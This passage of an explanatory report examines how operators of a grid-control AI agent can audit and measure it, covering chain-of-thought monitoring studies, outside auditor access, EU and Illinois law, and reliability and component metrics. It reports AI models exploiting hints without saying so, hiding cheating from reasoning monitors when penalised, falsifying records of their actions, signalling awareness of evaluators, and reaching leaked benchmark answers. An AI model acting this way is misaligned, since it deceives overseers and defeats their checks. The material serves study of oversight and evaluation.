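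Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where a wrong answer earned a reward if it followed a hint. The model learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its traces.

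A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and justified each answer plausibly. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model scored very differently in the two experiments, so a faithfulness score means little without knowing which test produced it.

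A model can follow a simple hint without reasoning about it, so the hint's absence from the trace may not be surprising. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models needed substantial help to hide a harmful aim when the task was hard enough to force them to work through that aim in writing. Producing a switching plan with many steps probably resembles this case more than answering a multiple-choice question does, though choosing between two equally safe breaker orders may not.

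Reading the trace can also catch misconduct that actions alone would not reveal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. But when they penalised the cheating model for suspicious reasoning during training, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Developers who penalise what a model writes in its trace may therefore make the trace useless as evidence.

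Results from 2026 are mixed. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its final answers. If models can barely control their reasoning on request, they should find it hard to disguise it. The Hugging Face transcripts are consistent with this. METR noticed that agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions showed no sign of trying to change their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly.

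Newer models may write their reasoning traces with a reader in mind, which would make the traces less candid. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" when asked whether it was in an evaluation. The model misbehaved much less than earlier models, but it also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

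A trace that mentions a problem is much stronger evidence that the problem occurred than a trace that doesn't mention it is evidence that it didn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forged note influenced a plan, and that traces mention such an influence 25% of the time when it is real and never otherwise. If the trace doesn't mention the note, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. The log should keep the trace, but the gate should not rely on it. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, since the same reasoning may fail next time. This is sensible for a plan that an engineer can check step by step, though a sound trace does not prove that the model used that reasoning.

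### What outside auditors may see and publish

A utility can examine its own logs, but it usually buys its model from a company, and only that company knows how the model was trained and how it behaves internally. Outside auditors could narrow this gap in knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

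METR set out a fuller proposal in October in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It covers three subjects: a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour; whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing; and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. The aim is to give the public evidence on all three, which requires deep access and the freedom to publish.

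Two recent arrangements partly meet this aim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the main terms. OpenAI describes its arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

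| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors see | Internal tools and information, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | What falls within the scope agreed for each assessment |
| What they may publish | Their own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Their own findings, though OpenAI can request a delay |
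| Who can redact | Anthropic, in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | OpenAI, for confidential information |

Anthropic's terms are the stronger of the two on paper. Categories fixed beforehand leave less room for argument than the word "confidential", and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. Readers at least know that something is missing. But a model's architecture can matter for safety, for example if it lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

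This overlap has caused friction before. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and limited direct quotations from raw reasoning to thirty. METR said it had marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

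The terms for one auditor may not apply to others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports before publication. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it pays Accenture, one of its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but does accept free access and computing credits. METR also acknowledged that its wish to keep companies willing to share information had influenced some of its judgements in drafting the Hugging Face report.

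Giving an auditor access to a company's internal records creates a security risk, because the auditor becomes a target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Auditors also need precise claims to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of their systems, and there is no settled method for measuring it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The town is in a better position because an auditor with the right records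 can confirm or refute a claim such as "The gate released no command that took the main line above 100 MW."

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a power line, since damage from an overload in July might cause a failure the following winter.

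An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed these duties, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. A system that disconnects customers to protect the main line would probably count as one, but an agent that only plans repairs might not, and its owner would need legal advice.

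The Act does not require an outside audit before use, even for a listed electricity system. The provider assesses its own compliance and keeps the documents for the authorities. Once the duties apply, it must also report serious incidents. It has at most two days to report one that causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which is longer than that deadline allows, so providers have a practical reason to have complete records before anything goes wrong.

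Illinois has gone further on audits, but its requirement applies to large developers of frontier AI, not to the utilities that build agents on their models. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective from the start of 2027, requires these developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first US state law to do so. A utility that wants an outsider to check its agent will have to arrange this itself, and should write access to the model's version history and incident reports into its contract with the supplier.

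## Measuring consistency, robustness and calibration

A log shows what an agent did on one occasion. Before letting it plan the next repair, the town's engineers also need to know whether it would do the same thing again, whether it would still plan well if the solver timed out or the crew worded the request differently, and whether it can tell its good plans from its bad ones. Most published tests of agents report only an average success rate, which doesn't show any of this.

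Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of tests across ten kinds of repair. Agent A always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, repairs that need two lines out of service at once. Agent B fails one time in ten on every kind. The engineers can use A for every kind except the tenth. They can't avoid B's failures this way, because any of its plans could be a bad one.

### Succeeding once or every time

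Two measures separate these agents. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of tries, at least one of eight independent tries is almost certain to succeed (pass@8), but all eight succeed only 43% of the time (pass^8). At a 50% success rate, pass@8 is still 99.6%, while pass^8 is 0.4%, so a developer who published only pass@8 could make an agent that fails half the time look nearly perfect.

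pass@k is a fair measure when a reliable check can pick out the good attempt. The agent can draft eight switching plans, and it does no harm if the solver rejects seven of them. For commands that take effect at once, pass^k is the better guide, because seven good switching operations do not make up for one that overloads the line.

When there are several kinds of task, engineers should calculate pass^k for each kind and then average the results. This gives 90% for Agent A and 43% for Agent B. Raising the overall success rate of 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for both and hide the difference again.

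### Consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics based on what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries require of their equipment. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Ten of them measure consistency, robustness and predictability. The other two measure rule violations, and the researchers leave them out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

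Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the score for one task is:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Engineers then average the scores over all tasks.

An agent that fails every time also scores 1. This is deliberate, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability, and consistent failures are easier to find and fix than random ones. But a high score alone doesn't show that the agent is correct. If the agent uses the winter rating in every July plan, all five plans will be wrong in the same way and the score will still be 1.

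The formula also flatters erratic agents when there are few runs. A coin-flip agent should score 0, but five flips rarely split evenly and cannot do so exactly. Its average score is 0.2, and in general it is 1 divided by the number of runs. Engineers can remove this bias from a score averaged over many tasks. With K runs per task:

corrected score = (K × score − 1) / (K − 1)

For five runs, this correction turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.60 into 0.50. Rabanser and colleagues chose not to apply it because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed. An operator cares more about the next run, so the corrected score seems more useful in a control room.

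Two further metrics compare the actions the agent took in different runs. One compares the mix of actions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two sets of proportions. The other compares their order by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Each score is 1 minus the average distance between pairs of runs. The table compares two later runs of the town's repair with the first.

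| Run | Actions in order | Mix score | Order score | Highest flow on main line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read meters, run solver, start generator, open north breaker, open south breaker | | | 95 MW |
| 2 | Read meters, run solver, start generator, open south breaker, open north breaker | 1.0 | 0.6 | 95 MW |
| 3 | Read meters, run solver, open north breaker, open south breaker, start generator | 1.0 | 0.6 | 130 MW |

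The agent makes a harmless swap in run 2 and overloads the line in run 3, yet both runs get the same score. An auditor can use the order score to see how much the agent's behaviour varies, but not whether the variation matters. To find that out, engineers would have to check each run against rules about which step must come first.

Resource consistency covers time, money and tool calls. For each resource, engineers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). Then:

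resource consistency = e^(−average CV)

If the agent takes 40 seconds on average to produce a plan, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the CV is 0.5 and the score is 0.61. According to the paper's appendix, the calculation uses only successful runs. A run that spent the whole repair window searching for a plan and then failed would not change the score, so a control room should also record the slowest run, successful or not.

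### Robustness

The three robustness metrics ask how much performance drops when something changes. The change can be a fault in a tool, a different format for data and commands, or a reworded request. All three use the same formula:

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, capped at 1

If the agent gets 80 of 100 plans right normally and 72 right when the crew rewords its requests, its score is 72/80, or 0.90. An agent that gets 10 right in both cases scores 1.00, although it is too inaccurate to use in the control room. Weak agents can score high on this measure because they have few correct plans to lose when the wording changes.

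The cap can hide useful information too. If rewording raised an agent's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the score would be 1, but the improvement would show that the agent is sensitive to wording and that the usual wording is poor. The ratio would also be 1 if the agent got 80 plans right with each wording, but not the same 80. Engineers should therefore also compare results task by task.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

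A consistent and robust agent will still make mistakes, so it helps if the agent can warn people about them. Rabanser and colleagues call this predictability and measure it by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. Engineers group tasks with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, average the gaps with more weight on larger groups, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one successful and one failed task in which the agent was more confident about the success. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

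The Brier score combines the two. With an outcome of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the version used here is:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose two agents each produce ten switching plans, of which eight are good.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the eight good plans | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence in the two bad plans | 80% | 30% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
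| Discrimination (counting ties as half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Although Agent C is perfectly calibrated, its confidence scores don't help the operator find the two bad plans. With Agent D, which is slightly miscalibrated, the operator could catch both by reviewing only the plans with less than 50% confidence.

The Brier score also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a plan has an 80% chance of success, an agent that reports 80% receives an average penalty of 0.16, while one that reports 100% receives 0.20.

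Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for its confidence after each task had ended, when it could review everything it had done. The town would have to ask earlier, after the plan was complete but before the first breaker opened. The answer might be less accurate then, because the agent would not yet have seen how the grid responded.

### Testing fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA (unrelated to the power-dispatch model of the same name) has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. A task counts as a success if the final database is correct. The researchers used 26 airline tasks with verified answers.

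The researchers planned to run each task five times. For models that allow it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. They note that agents may be less consistent in normal use, where some randomness often improves accuracy.

The team's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, publishes the scores. These GAIA results for four of the models come from the university's *Benchmark* page and its *Provider* page for Google.

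| GAIA score | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 46.7% | 62.8% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mix of actions | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Order of actions | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Resource consistency | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
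| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The paper's main claim is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On average across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85.

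Part of this slow growth comes from the formulas. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency and 0.92 for robustness, largely because it failed so steadily, and this left better agents little room to improve. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku had the same outcome consistency as Gemini 3.5 Flash with less than a sixth of the accuracy.

It is possible to bring accuracy back in. The chance of succeeding twice in a row on one task is p², which equals p − p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Averaging over tasks gives:

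pass^2 = accuracy − (1 − corrected outcome consistency) / 4

If each task had five runs, pass^2 on GAIA was about 8% for Claude 3 Haiku, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By this measure, repeated success improved greatly over the two years. GPT-5.5 still stands out because its chance of succeeding twice is more than 12 points below its chance of succeeding once, compared with 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pass^2 is probably more useful to an operator choosing an agent, and the original metric to a developer investigating why an agent is erratic.

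**Consistency.** Every agent was more consistent in its mix of actions than in their order. On GAIA, the mix scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 and the order scores from 0.53 to 0.79. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Resource use varied widely, and its lowest GAIA score, 0.54, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 62% of the mean.

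Consistency depends heavily on the kind of task. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's average consistency is 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, which has fewer tools and fewer ways to use them. A control-room agent with a short list of permitted commands is closer to the τ-bench case, although a storm could make its job more open-ended.

**Robustness.** On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with faults injected, and all scored at least 0.91 with changed formats. Agents had more trouble with reworded questions, scoring from 0.66 to 1.00. The fault test was milder than it sounds, which may explain why agents handled broken tools better than casually typed questions.

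The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudo-code, however, the fault injector then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it returns an error to the agent. Out of 1,000 calls, 200 would hit a fault but only about 21 (200 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would fail. If the tests ran as the pseudo-code describes, an agent making 20 calls would have seen no failed call in about two-thirds of runs.

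Most of the faults were also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections made up 90% of them, and the rest were incomplete, garbled or empty replies. None was a complete, believable reply with a wrong value, such as a reading from a meter frozen at 92 MW. We can therefore learn very little from these scores about the sensor failures that worry grid operators most.

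The rewording test has a different problem, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and some of those shown in the paper changed the task. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and a reworded version named Paris, which gave away part of the answer. In another example, produced at a different strength setting, a passenger's three "checked bags" became three bags. In a control room, a difference that small could determine whether a line was safe to touch, so a person should confirm that each reworded request keeps its original meaning.

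The τ-bench scores show how the ratio favours weak agents. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.98, and the university's *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.92. GPT-5.2 loses a larger share of its accuracy when the request changes, but its rewording score of 0.87 still means it completes about 53% of reworded tasks, far more than Claude 3 Haiku completes with the original wording.

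**Predictability.** Calibration has improved markedly in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Calibration scores on GAIA ranged from 0.38 to 0.97. Discrimination has not improved as much. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so the newer model's confidence matches its overall accuracy more closely but is a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

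This is partly a side effect of progress. Older models fail on many questions that are obviously too hard for them, while better models fail mostly on questions that look easy. The operator still has the same problem, because a better model's remaining mistakes come with nearly the same confidence as its correct answers.

On harder GAIA questions, costs became less predictable for most models. Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions. Calibration and discrimination got slightly worse. Robustness showed no clear pattern with difficulty, so an agent that copes well with changes on easy tasks will probably cope about as well on hard ones.

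The latest results cover models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Princeton University reports that the newest models were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The same team produced these results using the same method, so they are not an independent replication of the original study.

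Some of the τ-bench scores may also come from fewer than the five planned runs. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 20.5% or 60.3%. Three runs give 78 results, of which 16 successes would round to 20.5% and 47 to 60.3%. With three runs, even an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.33 for outcome consistency.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

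All these metrics depend on correct grading. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier review found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24 tasks and compared the results.

| | Original 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: accuracy | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: calibration | 0.56 | 0.77 |
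| Gemini 2.5 Pro: robustness | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy | 47.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: calibration | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: robustness | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Removing the tasks with wrong answer keys improved calibration, because an agent that solves such a task and reports high confidence is marked wrong and looks overconfident. These errors in the benchmark caused much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent overconfidence. Robustness fell for both models. A task with an impossible answer key fails both with and without a change, so it adds nothing to either side of the robustness ratio, and with only 26 tasks left, chance can move the score.

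Errors can also make an agent look better than it is. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA tests, it found three ways for agents to reach the answers. Each task's folder contained a file with the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark was running, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team closed all three. It also found that every task with a particular type of spreadsheet failed, whatever the agent did, because a software component was missing, and such repeated failures would count as perfect consistency.

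The outcome-consistency formula also needed correcting. Its first version gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The mistake, which four readers noticed, made the outcome-consistency scores in the first preprint too low, so they are not comparable with the current ones.

Grading can affect results enough to change the conclusion. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, did far better on a benchmark called CORE-Bench when the team ran it with different supporting software and corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

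For the town, this means an engineer should solve every test case independently before any agent sees it, and read a sample of the failures afterwards. If several good agents fail the same case in the same way, the engineer should recheck the answer key.

### When an agent should decline

Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or asks a person. Ordinary accuracy scores do not reflect this. GAIA, for example, marks answers as right or wrong, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a confident wrong answer.

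Suppose the town gives two agents 100 requests each. Agent E produces 80 good plans and 20 bad ones. Agent F produces 70 good plans and 12 bad ones, and hands the other 18 requests to the operator. Average success favours E, but F gives the operator fewer bad plans to catch. A separate measure makes this visible:

abstention rate = requests declined / (requests declined + wrong answers)

For F this is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and for E it is zero. Engineers need to report it with the number of good plans, because an agent that declined everything would score 100%. They should also work out how many of the declined requests the agent could have handled, since each one takes up the operator's time.

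An agent that never declines can still be useful if its confidence scores separate good plans from bad ones, because the control room can set a threshold and send any plan that scores below it to a person. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by dropping each agent's least confident answers and checking whether accuracy rose among the rest. On GAIA, it rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if answers had been dropped at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

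All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, but Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of task may therefore fail for another, so the town would have to set its threshold using its own switching plans. A stale meter reading or a solver's failure to converge would be a safer reason to refer a plan to the operator than the agent's reporting low confidence.

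### Two objections

Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful while agents are imperfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like Agents A and B. One objection is that capable agents will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming 100% confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve.

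The arithmetic partly supports the objection, because true outcome consistency can never be lower than (2 × accuracy − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so two agents could differ widely in consistency. At 99% it is 0.96, which leaves little room for difference. The objection therefore gets stronger as agents become more accurate, at least for outcome consistency. It does not apply to robustness in the same way, because an agent with 99% accuracy on clean data could still fail badly when a meter freezes. The 1% of cases that an agent gets wrong are also the ones that matter most in a switching operation.

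The other objection is that people do not always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that can find several routes to a goal may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out any metric that does not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it lets a supplier leave out whichever metric looks worst, so a buyer should choose the metrics before seeing the results.

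Variety is useful while the grid agent is looking for a plan, because the solver can test many ideas at no risk. Once the operator has approved a plan, the agent should carry out the same steps in the same order every time.

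## Scores for tool use, memory, planning and teamwork

An agent that fails one repair in ten may be picking the wrong tool, forgetting a limit it read earlier, planning badly, or misunderstanding another agent. Repeated runs show how often it fails but don't identify the cause. A correct result can also hide an unsafe step, so the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends basing the decision to release an agent on evidence about its process as well as its results, in case it is just "getting lucky".

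### Four component scores

Al-Refai and colleagues collect four scores, each for one part of an agent's work.

| Score | Formula | What engineers must record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) | α × selection accuracy + β × usage efficiency + γ × call precision | Every tool call and its parameters, and an expert's answer for the right tool and values |
| Memory Coherence and Retrieval (MCR) | (context preservation × information retention) / (1 + retrieval delay) | The constraints and facts the agent received, which ones it still keeps later, and the time each retrieval took |
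| Strategic Planning Index (SPI) | goal decomposition × adaptability × (1 − error rate) | The planned steps, the ideal number of steps, every change of circumstances and the agent's response, and failed steps |
| Component Synergy Score (CSS) | (use of shared outputs × cohesion) / (1 + conflict rate) | Messages between agents, which ones the recipients used, handoff delays, duplicated tasks and deadlocks |

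In the tool score, selection accuracy is how often the agent picks the most appropriate tool, and call precision is how often it gives the tool suitable parameters. Usage efficiency falls when the agent makes unnecessary calls or wastes resources. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The score is meant to detect "tool hallucination", in which an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or sends it the wrong parameters.

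To score memory, the town's engineers could give the grid agent ten constraints, such as the 100 MW limit and the crew's deadline, along with twenty meter readings. After the agent has spent several hours on other work, they would check how many constraints it still follows (context preservation) and how many readings it can recall (information retention).

In the planning score, goal decomposition is the number of sub-tasks the agent identifies divided by the optimal number. Adaptability is the share of unexpected changes, such as a generator failure, after which the agent finds a working new plan within a set time. The error rate is failed actions divided by attempted steps.

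The first part of the teamwork score is the fraction of shared outputs that another agent used. Cohesion measures how smoothly work passes between agents, with 1 meaning an immediate handoff. The conflict rate is the number of duplicated tasks or deadlocks per task cycle.

### Origin and evidence

Al-Refai and colleagues take all four scores from the Agentic Application Evaluation Framework of RagaAI, a company that makes software for testing AI. They date the framework's white paper to June 2024. In their June 2025 review of trust and security in agent systems, Raza and colleagues present the tool and teamwork scores as their own new metrics, but if the white paper's date is right, both names were already about a year old.

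The definitions differ as well. The tool score of Raza and colleagues has five parts, each from 0 to 1:

- whether the agent called a tool when it needed one and refrained when it didn't (Sel)
- whether the parameters were valid (Arg)
- whether the call ran without errors (Exec)
- whether the sub-task that needed the tool came out right (Out)
- how little time, text and how many calls it took (Eff)

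The fourth part improves the score. An agent could pick the right solver, enter the right values, and then copy the flow for the wrong line from the output, and still get full marks on the three-part score.

Raza and colleagues offer two ways to combine the parts. One is a weighted average with weights that add up to 1. The other is a geometric mean, which with equal weights is:

TUE = (Sel × Arg × Exec × Out × Eff)^(1/5)

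If any part is zero, the geometric mean is zero, whereas the average could still be 0.8. The geometric mean falls much less when a part is poor but not zero. An agent that enters invalid parameters in half its calls and is otherwise perfect scores 0.90 on the average and 0.87 on the geometric mean. An optional penalty divides either result by 1 + λ × overhead, where overhead also runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets its weight.

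The two versions of the teamwork score have little in common except the name. Raza and colleagues describe theirs only in words, saying that it credits actions by one agent that enable or improve the results of others. A reviewer agent that stops a dangerous switching plan would earn credit under that description, but the formula in the table might count the disagreement as a conflict and lower the score. A supplier that quotes a "Component Synergy Score" therefore needs to say which version it used.

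Neither survey reports a test of any of these scores against real failures. Raza and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual synthesis and give no scores for actual agents. To validate the planning score, for instance, researchers would have to score a range of agents, record their later accidents and near misses, and check whether the score predicted these better than task success alone. Until then, a high score is weak evidence of safety, even if the numbers behind it are correct.

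### Flaws in the formulas

**Memory.** The formula adds the retrieval delay to the pure number 1, so the score depends on the unit of time. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its constraints, recalls 90% of its facts and takes half a second to retrieve them. With the delay in seconds, the score is (0.9 × 0.9) / 1.5, or 0.54. With the same delay in milliseconds, it is 0.81 / 501, or about 0.0016. Al-Refai and colleagues say that the delay is usually in seconds, but scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same unit.

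Speed can also make up for forgetting. An agent that remembers everything but takes one second scores 0.50, less than the forgetful agent's 0.54. No control room would accept a one-in-ten chance of forgetting the 100 MW limit to save half a second. The score also treats all constraints alike, so forgetting that limit lowers it as much as forgetting the preferred format for shift reports. Dividing the delay by the longest acceptable delay would fix the units, but not the other two problems.

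**Planning.** Suppose the best plan for a job has ten steps, and an agent with an adaptability of 0.8 and an error rate of 0.1 finds exactly ten. Its score is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it splits the same job into fifteen steps, goal decomposition becomes 15/10, or 1.5, and the longer plan raises the score to 1.08, above the index's apparent maximum of 1.

The true increase could be even larger. If one step failed in both cases, the error rate would also fall from 1/10 to 1/15, and the score would reach 1.12. Engineers could cap goal decomposition at 1, or invert the ratio when the agent plans too many steps, which would give the longer plan 0.48. Neither fix accounts for what the steps are, so a plan that opens the breakers before starting the generator could get the same score as the safe plan, which has the same number of steps.

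Adaptability also has a gap, because its score is zero divided by zero if nothing changes unexpectedly during the test. Engineers therefore have to stage disturbances themselves, and an agent's score will depend heavily on how difficult those disturbances are.

**Tools.** The weights in the tool-use score are not fixed, and changing them can reverse a ranking. For example, Agent G usually picks the right tool and the right values but runs the solver far more often than it needs to, while Agent H makes fewer unnecessary runs but more mistakes.

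| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Selection accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Usage efficiency | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Call precision | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Score with weights 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

H wins with equal weights, and G wins when efficiency has little weight. A company that pays for every call might reasonably prefer equal weights, while the town should prefer the second weighting because extra solver runs are harmless. But a supplier can also try several sets of weights and publish the one that ranks its own agent first.

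Weights also don't correct for the mix of calls. If an agent makes 95 solver calls with correct parameters but gets all five breaker commands wrong, its call precision is still 95%. Engineers should calculate the score separately for calls that only read or compute and calls that change something.

**Teamwork.** Al-Refai and colleagues define cohesion as the inverse of the average delay between agents, but also say that 1 represents an immediate handoff, which contradicts the definition. By that definition, a one-second delay gives a cohesion of 1, a tenth of a second gives 10, and an immediate handoff gives infinity.

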